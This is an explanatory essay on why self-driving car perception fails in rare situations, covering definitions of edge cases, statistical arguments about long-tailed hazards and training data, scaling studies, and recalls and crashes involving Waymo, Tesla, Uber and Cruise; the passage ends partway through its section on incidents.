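# Edge cases in autonomous driving: why perception fails in rare situations, and what is done about it

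## How self-driving cars perceive the road and what counts as an edge case

In a self-driving car, a computer does some or all of the driving. It perceives the road through sensors, estimates where other vehicles and people are heading, and steers, accelerates and brakes accordingly. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs the leading driverless service in the US. Its robotaxis had driven more than 200 million miles by August 2026, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). That same month, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) described a fleet that was expanding to 15 US cities and still encountering situations it was not prepared for.

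Nearly all of those miles were ordinary. Problems tend to arise in unusual situations, such as a flooded road, a closed freeway lane, a police officer directing traffic by hand, or low sun in the camera. Engineers call these edge cases or corner cases. Strictly, a corner case combines two or more extremes, but driving researchers rarely distinguish the two terms.

### From the sensors to the steering

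A car approaches a junction in daylight. A person is resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign at the kerb.

The car's cameras capture colour and text, such as the red octagon and the word on it, but a single image doesn't directly measure distance. Lidar measures distance by firing laser pulses and timing their reflections. It produces a three-dimensional cloud of points in which the pole, the plate on top and the person appear as shapes at known distances. Radar uses radio waves in a similar way. Its picture is usually coarser, but it measures speed directly and works better in rain, fog and dust. The hardware described in Waymo (2024), which has since entered driverless service, has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with overlapping views out to as much as 500 metres. The cars also carry microphones, which can often locate a siren before the emergency vehicle comes into view (Waymo,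 2026). Combining all these streams into one estimate is called sensor fusion.

In the traditional design, a chain of separate programs processes the sensor data. Detection locates objects, and classification gives each one a label from a fixed list, such as pedestrian, cyclist or stop sign. Engineers usually call these early steps perception. Tracking links the detections from one moment to the next, so that the system recognises a person at the kerb as the same person a tenth of a second later and can estimate their speed and heading. Prediction assigns probabilities to what each tracked object might do over the next few seconds, such as the person staying put or stepping into the road. Planning weighs possible paths for the car against those predictions, the traffic rules and a map, and picks one. A controller then turns the path into steering and braking.

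Each program receives only the output of the one before it, so the planner never gets the camera image. If the classifier has no category for a hand-held sign, the planner has little chance of distinguishing it from a sign fixed in the ground, even if the difference was obvious in the image.

An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one learned network that maps sensor data to a driving path. Engineers don't have to decide in advance which facts about a scene to label; they hope the model will learn what matters from enough driving. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi among the companies taking this approach, with Tesla using only cameras. Engineers who want to know why the car pulled away may have no list of objects to check. Waymo told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet its safety bar. Axios points out that the standards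 Waymo wants everyone to adopt also favour the company with the longest record of testing.

In practice the designs have become more alike, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a hybrid in which a fast network fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects, and a slower vision-language model, trained on both images and text, interprets strange scenes. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. Waymo trains these parts together, as in an end-to-end model, but the system still outputs explicit objects and road features, and a separate layer checks every proposed path before the car follows it. In Waymo's example of a burning vehicle, the lane past it may be free, so the geometry alone would favour driving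 on, but the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn round or take another street.

### Who is driving, and where

The consequences of a perceptual error depend on whether a person is watching the road. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary from the engineering society SAE International, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, in which the system steers, brakes or does both while a human supervises. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is in this category despite its name. Someone who stops paying attention is still the driver, because SAE assigns roles by the system's design, regardless of what the person does.

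SAE uses the term automated driving system (ADS) for Level 3 and above. ANSI (2018) quotes the definition as hardware and software that are "collectively capable of performing the entire" driving task "on a sustained basis". At Level 3, a person must still be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 robotaxi has no such person, so it must handle difficult situations itself or at least come to a safe stop.

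An ADS below Level 5 does all this only within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which its makers designed it. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) mentions environment, geography, time of day and the features of road and traffic. Standardland's *ODD* gives the narrow example of a vehicle that drives only inside a fixed area, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. The ODD gives developers a first defence against edge cases, since a company whose cars cannot handle snow can keep them out of it. But a car designed for dry roads can still meet a cloudburst halfway through a trip, and many oddities, such as a fallen tree, occur within the ODD.

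### Rare in the world or missing from the data

People in the industry usually define edge cases by how rarely they occur. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, described them to Tech Brew as "odd or unique examples" that are unlikely to come up in regular driving. The same article does not count the trouble Waymo's cars have had with school buses as an edge case, because school buses are common.

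In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, defines an edge case as a situation that is missing from the training data or under-represented in it, however common it is on the road. People wearing shorts in winter can be an edge case, and so can high-visibility vests if the company avoided roadworks on its training drives. Koopman's own team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because it had never trained in rain or in construction zones.

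This definition is more useful for explaining failures, because a network learns from its data, and how often something occurs in the world matters only as far as the data reflect it. Koopman also holds that any mistake by a car without an equipment defect is, by definition, an edge case. That is harder to accept, because it leaves no way to find out whether missing data caused a given mistake, and Koopman notes in the same essay that extra training sometimes fails to fix a fault.

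*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) formalizes the data-based definition of a corner case. Let x be what the sensor records, such as an image, y its correct label, and P the distribution of such pairs in the training data. A new observation is a corner case if and only if P(x, y) ≈ 0.

The probability can be close to zero because the object is new or because the condition is new. Schmidt and colleagues call the first a semantic case, such as an aeroplane on an otherwise typical street. Here P(y) ≈ 0, and the patch of the image that the object fills is also unfamiliar, although the image as a whole looks normal. They call the second a covariate case, such as the usual cars and pedestrians in fog. Here the label is familiar, so P(y) > 0, but the image as a whole resembles nothing in training, so P(x) ≈ 0. Inputs that differ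 statistically from the training data are called out-of-distribution (OOD), and they need not be extreme. Koopman gives the example of a road still damp after rain, which a system with data only from dry days and wet days might treat as either dry or wet.

Whether something is an edge case on this definition therefore depends on the particular system and the time. Fog stops being an edge case once the training set contains enough foggy images. However, no two photographs are identical, so nearly every new image would have probability zero if only exact matches counted. The definition therefore needs a measure of similarity. One of the measures that Schmidt and colleagues propose is distance within the internal representations of a neural network, and the boundary might well fall elsewhere with a different network.

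New combinations of ordinary things fit this scheme less well, because each element may appear thousands of times in the data while the combination never does. Schmidt and colleagues accept that a known object in an odd place may count, depending on whether the model is sensitive to location, and they leave cases that unfold over time to future work. But the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of things being combined, which helps explain the long tail of situations that are each improbable but together carry a large share of the risk.

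### Classifying the cases

An older approach sorts edge cases by example. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) sorts camera edge cases into five levels, from easiest to hardest to detect.

| Level | What is unusual | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Values in part or all of the image | Dead pixels, a leaf on the windscreen, a blinding sunset |
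| Domain | The general look or setting of the road | Piles of snow, traffic on the left after a trip to Britain |
| Object | A single thing | A bear in a residential street, a person on crutches |
| Scene | The number or place of familiar things | A demonstration, a tree lying across the road |
| Scenario | A pattern over time | A person stepping out from behind a parked trailer |

Florian Heidecker and colleagues extended the levels to lidar and radar in *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (2021), and added a "method layer" for cases that originate in the learned model. Lists like these help a team decide what to film or stage, but they are a poor guide to which situations will be difficult for a given car, because they are based on what people find unusual. For example, Breitenstein and colleagues list a rush-hour traffic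 jam as an anomaly, while Schmidt and colleagues point out that the Level 3 systems of BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams.

Safety engineers have traditionally focused on broken parts, but edge cases can create hazards even when every component works as designed. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is the standard for such hazards. Their causes include a failure to perceive the surroundings correctly, a lack of robustness to changes in sensor input or environment, and unexpected decisions by the software. A "triggering condition" is whatever in the scenario sets off the hazard.

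The standard divides scenarios into four areas, which Ansys, a maker of engineering software, summarises as known safe, known unsafe, unknown safe and unknown unsafe. Developers can test a known hazard directly, but they can't write a test for an unknown one. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes the aim for unknown hazards as showing that the car is sufficiently unlikely to meet them. "Known" refers to what the developers know, which can differ from what the training data contain. For example, snow is a known hazard, but it is also an edge case for a model trained only in the desert.

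### One stop sign, three ways to fail

Koopman's best example is a person holding the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the person is a pedestrian, the car should stop, let them cross if they want to, and then go. If the pole is loose and the person is a road worker, the car should stop and wait until the worker flips the sign to "slow". Any good training set contains signs, poles and people, but the right behaviour depends on how they are related, and the clues are incomplete. The worker probably wears a bright vest, but the construction zone might be hidden round a corner. A detailed, up-to-date map would show whether a permanent sign belongs there, but the car may not have one.

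The car may fail to detect the road worker's sign because glare has washed out the camera image or because nothing similar appeared in the training data. It would then continue into the roadworks. Better planning would not help, because the planner would have no information about the sign.

The sign may instead be *detected but misread*. The software detects a person and a stop sign but treats the sign as a permanent one. The car stops, then pulls out when the way appears clear, perhaps towards oncoming traffic in the only open lane. Sharper cameras may not prevent this error, because the sensors captured everything they needed to and the software misinterpreted it.

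The system may also *read the scene correctly but respond wrongly*. It may identify a worker holding a temporary sign, yet drive off after the usual stop-sign pause or keep blocking the lane once the sign has turned to "slow". *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for planning software, uses a vehicle in the way to show that identifying an object isn't enough to determine the right response. The car may need to stop if the vehicle blocks the lane, yield if it occupies a junction, or pass carefully if there is room beside it.

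To a bystander, a misread sign and a wrong answer can look identical, because in both cases the car stopped and then went. To tell them apart, investigators need a record of the objects and labels inside the system, which a modular or hybrid design produces as it runs but a pure end-to-end model may not. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, suspects that the harder problems lie beyond detection, though this is an impression rather than a measurement. He told Tech Brew that general-purpose vision software does "a pretty good job" with visual oddities, such as someone walking down the street with a disco ball, and that cases which require reasoning about human behaviour are trickier.

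### "Edge case" as an excuse

Koopman complains that company publicists use the term "edge case" to dismiss incidents, saying that the situation was rare, nobody was hurt, and the cars are still learning. Tsipursky (2026) makes a similar point in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, asking what a robotaxi that outperforms human drivers on an average road will do when conditions become unruly.

Arithmetic supports the complaint, because an event that is rare for one driver can be routine for a large fleet. Waymo, which drives millions of miles a week, writes of "one-in-a-million events we regularly encounter." A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter a once-in-a-million-miles event about once in 83 years. A fleet that drives three million miles a week would encounter it about three times a week.

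Developers can fairly reply that nobody can collect every case in advance, and Waymo, Olson and Koopman all agree. Human drivers also face situations they have never seen before, so it is reasonable to compare overall harm, and Waymo reports a more than ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. Regulators do not demand perfection either. A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for ADS on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules require that a system pose no unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

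These replies defend a fleet's overall record much better than its handling of a particular incident, because an average over mostly ordinary miles reveals little about floods or hand signals, and because the company knows about a case once it has happened. Koopman wants a car that meets an edge case to respond safely on the spot, which today often means asking a remote human assistant. Koopman also wants engineers to fix the cause the first time they see it, without waiting for an embarrassing news story.

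## Statistical arguments about why rare situations are hard to learn

A company that fixes faults as soon as it sees them still has to wait for them to appear, which for the most serious faults can take longer than any test programme.

### Proving safety by driving

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the US research organisation RAND, worked out how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to show that it kills no more people than human drivers do. Suppose a car has a probability F of a fatal failure in any given mile. Its chance of completing n miles without one is (1 − F)^n, which for small F is almost exactly e^(−Fn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than F, testers need a clean record so long that a car with rate F would have had only a 5% chance of achieving it. Setting e^(−Fn) = 0.05 gives

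n = −ln(0.05) / F ≈ 3 / F

In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That case requires the fewest miles, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% for a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would take 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths. For an 80% chance of detecting that the cars were safer than human drivers, testers would need 11 billion miles if the cars were 20% safer and 215 billion if they were 5% safer.

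Waymo, the largest fleet, had passed 200 million miles by August 2026 and is approaching the lowest of these figures. That distance would give about 89% confidence if nobody had died in those miles. A single death would raise the requirement for 95% confidence from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Injuries are much easier to study. Human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and 161 million miles would be enough to detect a 20% improvement.

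The formula treats each mile as an independent draw. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, a 2019 post on Phil Koopman's blog, objects that every car in a fleet has the same software defects. One storm can therefore cause the same failure in hundreds of cars. Software updates are another problem, because miles driven with the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

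Aerospace engineers knew about the basic difficulty long before RAND took it up. Ladkin (2025), in the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complains that RAND's report mentions neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini, who preceded it by almost 25 years. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concludes that it may be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them are on the road. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose that a company start with a small fleet, use its record of safe operation to justify a somewhat larger one, and repeat the process, keeping the risk acceptable at each stage. This helps the company decide when to expand, but it doesn't help engineers predict what will go wrong next.

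### The heavy tail

Testing can improve one car much more than another with the same failure rate. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) imagines cars that meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles and are tested for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the test will reveal each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers will fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, the test will reveal only about 1% of them. Fixing those would reduce the average rate from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million.

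Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of hazard, each occurring on average once per billion miles, so that a car meets one every 100,000 miles. The first ten million miles produce about 100 hazards, nearly all of different kinds, and fixing those kinds removes about 1% of the risk. After m miles, the fleet has met an average share 1 − e^(−m/10⁹) of the kinds. If every fix works, the average distance between the remaining hazards is then 100,000 × e^(m/10⁹) miles.

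| Miles driven | Kinds met and fixed | Miles between remaining hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1% | 101,000 |
| 100 million | 10% | 111,000 |
| 1 billion | 63% | 272,000 |
| 3 billion | 95% | 2 million |

Real hazards differ in frequency, so a real fleet would meet the common ones first. Its record would improve quickly at first and then more slowly, which makes early progress a poor guide to later progress. The table also assumes, optimistically, that engineers notice every hazard and that no repair breaks something else. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman argues that a heavy tail could create a ceiling, making it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, finding failures and fixing them, and that cars therefore need a way to detect that they are facing something new.

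A company can estimate how far along this road it is, even without knowing how many kinds of hazard exist. The method goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. Count all the hazards met so far, N, and the kinds that have turned up exactly once, N₁. The probability that the next hazard will be of an unseen kind is then roughly

N₁ / N

The reasoning is that a kind seen only once was unseen until that sighting, so the number of such kinds indicates how often new ones are still appearing. In the example above, a billion miles produce about 10,000 hazards, and about 3,680 kinds appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is therefore 3,680 divided by 10,000, or about 37%, which matches the share of kinds that the fleet has not yet encountered.

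The estimate depends on what counts as a kind of situation. An engineer who lists "fallen tree at night" and "fallen tree by day" separately will have more one-off entries and a higher estimate. The estimate also assumes that the next miles will resemble the previous ones, which is doubtful when a service opens in a new city. It measures how likely a new kind of situation is, but not how much harm it would do.

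### Why a rare example teaches so little

Even when the cars have encountered a hazard, the network may learn little from it. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) showed in a theoretical model that when data are long-tailed, a learner must memorise the labels of one-off examples to approach the best possible accuracy, because it cannot distinguish the examples that represent a whole class of future cases from the outliers.

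Networks learn by gradient descent. For each example in a batch, the computer calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. It then averages the results to get the gradient and uses it to adjust the parameters to reduce the error. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, examine what happens to the gradient when only safety-critical events, a share p of the data, carry useful information and the contributions of ordinary driving average out to zero.

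Under Liu and Feng's assumptions, the gradient is still correct on average, but including ordinary examples makes its variance at least 1/p times as large as it would be without them, where p is the probability that an example contains a critical event. If p is one in a million, the variance is at least a million times larger and the typical error at least a thousand times larger. With batches of 1,000 examples, only about one batch in 1,000 would contain a critical event. The variance grows as 1/p, which Liu and Feng describe as exponential in the rarity because they define rarity as a logarithm, r = −log₁₀ p.

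The theorem needs two conditions that tend to hold at different stages of training. The first is that ordinary driving contributes nothing to the average gradient, which is most plausible late in training, when the network already handles ordinary driving. The second is that the size of an example's gradient is unrelated to whether the event is critical. Liu and Feng expect this to hold mainly at the beginning, when the parameters are still random. Later, a case that the network gets badly wrong should produce a larger gradient than a routine one, which offsets part of the dilution. They say that neither condition has to hold strictly in practice. The theorem seems right about the direction of the effect, but its factor of a million seems unreliable.

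Training only on rare events would reduce the noise, if someone can identify them. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, point out that the network needs near misses as well as crashes, so that it can learn from both successful escapes and failures. Even a recorded crash may be mostly uneventful driving until the last few seconds.

Noise aside, the usual training objective gives rare cases little weight. *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation* (2026) writes the average risk of a model as a sum over patterns z,

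R = Σ p(z) · r(z)

where p(z) is how often the pattern occurs and r(z) is the model's error on it. If a situation makes up a millionth of the data and the model gets it wrong every time, it adds only a millionth to the average. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that sells driver-assistance and self-driving technology, give the example of a motorcyclist who has fallen and is lying in the road. A system might fail in every variation of that scene and still have an excellent average.

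### How much data would be enough

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, then estimate what solving the problem with data alone would require. Their proof is in a companion post, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026).

Suppose that the i-th most common kind of situation has a probability proportional to i^(−b), with b greater than 1. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow this pattern, known as a Zipf distribution. A smaller b means a heavier tail. A system that has mastered the i most common kinds will still fail on the rest, whose combined probability ε is about i^(1−b). To reduce its error to ε, the system therefore has to master kinds with probabilities as low as p ≈ ε^(b/(b−1)).

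If the system could learn a kind of situation from one sighting, it would need about T = 1/p examples to learn a kind with probability p. The error would then fall as T^(−(b−1)/b). This is called the missing-mass rate because the remaining error is the total probability of the kinds not yet seen.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that a model must see a rare kind of example more than once to learn from it. Over T examples, a kind with frequency p pushes the relevant parameter in the right direction about pT times. Ordinary examples push it back and forth, because driving often has several right answers and the data show only the one the driver chose. These random pushes partly cancel out, and their sum grows as √(T/d), where d is the input dimension. The correct pushes outweigh the random ones once pT > √(T/d), which means T > 1/(d·p²). Because p is now squared, the exponent is halved to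 (b−1)/2b.

The table shows both exponents, and how many times more data a developer would need to cut the error from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶.

| b | Exponent, one sighting enough | Data needed | Exponent, with noise | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | × 10⁶ | 0.33 | × 10¹² |
| 2 | 0.50 | × 10⁸ | 0.25 | × 10¹⁶ |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | × 10¹² | 0.17 | × 10²⁴ |
| 1.25 | 0.20 | × 10²⁰ | 0.10 | × 10⁴⁰ |

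Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua emphasise the bottom right corner. But at b = 1.25 the simple missing-mass calculation already rules out brute-force data collection, since nobody can collect 10²⁰ times more driving. The pessimistic conclusion therefore comes mostly from the choice of b, and the noise makes a practical difference only for lighter tails.

They chose b = 1.25 because it gives an exponent of 0.1, close to the values they cite from language models. That agreement is weak evidence because the formula can produce any exponent between 0 and 0.5 with a suitable b. They also attribute exponents below 0.1 to the "Chinchilla" study of language models, but that study's fit put the data exponent nearer 0.3. An exponent of 0.3 would correspond to b = 2.5 and a factor of about 10¹³, which is 27 orders of magnitude smaller than the factor for 0.1 but still far out of reach.

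The proof concerns a very simple network with one hidden layer. One common type of example makes up 90% of the data and has two equally correct labels, one of which is chosen at random each time. Each rare example has a single correct label, which can be assigned at random, so learning one doesn't help with the others. The authors conjecture that deep networks would do even worse, because noise builds up from layer to layer. But deep networks might do better, because they can reuse what they learn in one case for another, which the construction rules out.

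Mobileye has a commercial interest in this conclusion. In its posts, the company warns against simply feeding more data into end-to-end models, as several competitors do, and then introduces Meteor, an in-house tool that looks for scenarios where a model fails and concentrates training on them. Mobileye describes the long tail as "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools". That is hard to reconcile with the example of b = 1.25, because by the same algebra an error of 10⁻⁶ would require the system to master about 10²⁴ kinds of situation, too many for any tool to list. Meteor can succeed only if a great many of those kinds have something in common.

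### What hazards have in common

The most important objection to these calculations is that they assume a system must learn each kind of hazard separately. Suppose the 10,000 hazards that each occur once per billion miles fall into 100 families of 100, with one family being, for example, things that have dropped off lorries. If learning one member of a family is enough for the rest, ten million miles of driving will remove about 63% of the risk instead of 1%.

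Pretraining on large image and text datasets might provide this kind of transfer. A model trained on pictures of sofas in living rooms may recognise one on a motorway. Liu and Feng consider such models promising, though still prone to hallucination, and note that people learn to drive in under a hundred hours. Mobileye also accepts in its posts that pretrained models strengthen the signal from rare cases. There is some evidence from driving itself. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports "combinatorial generalization", in which a model trained on enough driving data handles new combinations of familiar elements.

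Only experiments can show how far learning about one situation transfers to related ones. A network may not connect situations that seem obviously related to a person, and too much transfer would lead a car to treat a road worker's stop sign like a permanent one.

Another reply is that a car can avoid an obstacle without identifying it. Many systems estimate occupancy, meaning which parts of the space around the car contain something solid. Such a system can put a mattress, a fallen tree and an aeroplane wing in a single category, "do not drive here", which removes a large part of the tail.

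Occupancy works best for large, solid objects. It helps a car detect that something is there, but helps much less with deciding what to do about it. A flooded road may look like a flat surface. A police officer's raised hand takes up very little space, and it matters only because of what it means. A car that brakes for everything it can't identify will also stop for plastic bags and steam, which is dangerous if a lorry is close behind. Mobileye's examples of rare situations include drivable ground that looks like a hazard and hazards that look drivable.

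### What scaling studies have found

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo (2025) found a clear benefit from larger training runs, although the most pessimistic calculations of how slowly data helps might lead developers to expect little. They trained 84 models of up to 118 million parameters on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Each model received five seconds of a scene and predicted how up to eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

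Prediction error fell as a power of the computing budget. For the best results, the number of training examples had to grow roughly as the 0.44 power of the budget, and the number of parameters as the 0.63 power. At a given budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed far more data for its size. The team suspects this is partly because driving data consist mostly of uneventful stretches, such as going straight ahead, so a model needs a lot of data to learn the less common manoeuvres.

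Larger models also drove better in simulation. The team fine-tuned them to control a car for 30 seconds in closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions change what happens next. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures declined steadily as training compute increased. In the 2024 study of imitation learning, by contrast, closed-loop driving did not improve indefinitely as the data grew, even though the models' predicted paths kept getting closer to the recorded ones. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that they varied only the scale of one simple design, whereas much of the earlier work compared models that differed in many ways at once.

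These results suggest that scaling still works, but they don't refute the argument about rare situations. The models received positions, road lines and traffic lights from an existing perception system, so the study did not test whether a car can recognise a strange object. The failure count included hesitation as well as collisions. The average can also keep improving while performance in the rarest situations hardly changes, as the formula for R shows.

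The results also suggested a limit, because a power law plus a constant, L = aC^(−k) + L∞, fitted the errors considerably better than a pure power law. The constant L∞ is the error that would remain however much computing power C the team added. It may reflect the real unpredictability of other road users, or only the limited data, overlapping training examples and coarse inputs. If the cause is real unpredictability, no amount of data would remove that error, and a calculation like Mobileye's, which extends a pure power law over dozens of orders of magnitude, is the wrong kind of forecast. Waymo's computing budgets covered little more than two orders of magnitude, which the team says is too few to establish a law for driving performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same warning about AI in general, calling scaling laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical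 guarantees".

Some of the data may also be cheaper to collect. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the movements of other road users and then tested them on the Waymo car. Ten miles of observing others helped as much as two to three miles of the car's own demonstrations. All the recordings came from Waymo's sensors, however, so footage from other vehicles might be less useful. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* suggests that the composition of the data also matters, and *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites work in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones.

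### How heavy the real tail is

No theorem gives the value of b. Two distributions can match on every kind of event that a fleet has met in 200 million miles and still differ completely on events that occur once in a billion miles. Koopman titled a 2018 slide on the subject "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)". In 2026, Koopman still wrote only that the tail "might be" too heavy for training to handle, and estimated that acceptable safety was at least a decade away, if it is possible at all.

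Liu and Feng call the shape of the tail "not essential", because any sufficiently rare event is hard to learn from. They are right about a single hazard, but the shape determines whether a company should keep repairing faults one by one, as Koopman's example of two cars shows.

*Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation* attempts to measure a tail directly, using internet videos. It separates how rare a pattern of movement is from how badly a particular model handles it. This distinction matters because safety depends on the tail of a system's failures, which can be much lighter than the tail of unusual things in the world. Most unusual things are harmless, and a car can pass a pedestrian in a strange hat without recognising the hat. However, people film what interests them, so the frequencies in the videos may not match those on the road.

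The long tail of rare situations also changes over time. A company can reduce the number of rare situations its vehicles encounter by narrowing their operational design domain, but expanding to another city adds more. New vehicles, fashions and road layouts also create kinds of situations that earlier data could not contain.

Operators could still use their own logs to judge whether repairing faults one by one has a reasonable chance of working in a given city. It does if the Good-Turing estimate, which is the estimated probability that the next hazard will be of a kind not yet seen, falls quickly as the fleet covers more miles there, but not if most hazards are still the first of their kind after hundreds of millions of miles.

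## What vehicles on public roads have got wrong

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. NHTSA also runs its own investigations. In a recall of self-driving software, the company usually sends out new software or restricts where the cars may drive, often before it files the paperwork. The cars seldom come off the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, examines individual incidents and recommends changes, but it cannot order recalls.

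Waymo filed five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026 that concern awkward situations on the road.

| Situation | Reported | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school bus (25E084) | December 2025 | 3,067 | Slowed or stopped, then moved off too early | New software, but violations continued |
| Flooded road (26E026) | May 2026 | 3,791 | Detected the water, slowed and drove on | Limits on where and when the cars drive |
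| Freeway construction zone (26E035) | June 2026 | 3,871 | Passed closure signs or drove between cones | New software, but cars entered closed lanes again |
| Closed freeway lane (26E086) | November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered the lane and kept driving | No freeway trips |
| Junction directed by police | November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for hand signals | New software |

Each recall covers all or most of Waymo's driverless cars at the time, so the number of cars recalled rises with the size of the fleet. Most of the cases can be sorted by whether the system missed something, misread it or responded wrongly.

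### Missed: Tesla in glare, fog and dust

The clearest failures of detection involve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of FSD crashes in poor visibility to an engineering analysis, which is required before the agency can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The document that opened the analysis, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, and lists six more for review. In the crashes NHTSA had examined, FSD did not detect that glare or dust had degraded the camera image, or it warned the driver only immediately before impact. It also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

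NHTSA suspects a defect specifically in the Tesla software that is supposed to recognise when the cameras have become unreliable and alert the driver. The alert matters because the driver is the only backup. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It also described glare, fog and dust as relatively common, so these are edge cases only if Tesla's training data lack them.

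Tesla began moving away from radar in mid-2021. It started work on an improved version of the warning software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. According to NHTSA, Tesla's analysis found that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

In its letter, NHTSA asks for all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone proves little, and other requests may be more informative, such as those about how far the system can detect objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare, and how soon it issues an alert after losing visibility. NHTSA is also looking at a 2024 change that turned the visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound, according to a Chinese report based on Electrek's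 coverage, 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026).

Tesla says that FSD is an assistance system and that the driver must supervise it. The company also claims that FSD is ten times safer than human drivers, and senators have asked for evidence, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026). Tesla is right under the standard definitions that the human is driving, but this doesn't answer the allegation that the driver gets no warning when supervision matters most.

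### Misread: from Uber and Cruise to closed freeway lanes

In the best-known case of misreading, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a dark road, away from any crossing, when the car hit her at 39 miles per hour. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other". With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she was moving into the car's path. When it finally registered an imminent collision, it waited another second before responding, a delay Uber had added to avoid braking for false alarms. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, reacted too late. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

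On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival. The robotaxi braked but ran into her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as it would after a minor scrape, and dragged her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that one camera had her legs in view but the software did not track them. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit, Cruise recalled 950 cars, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

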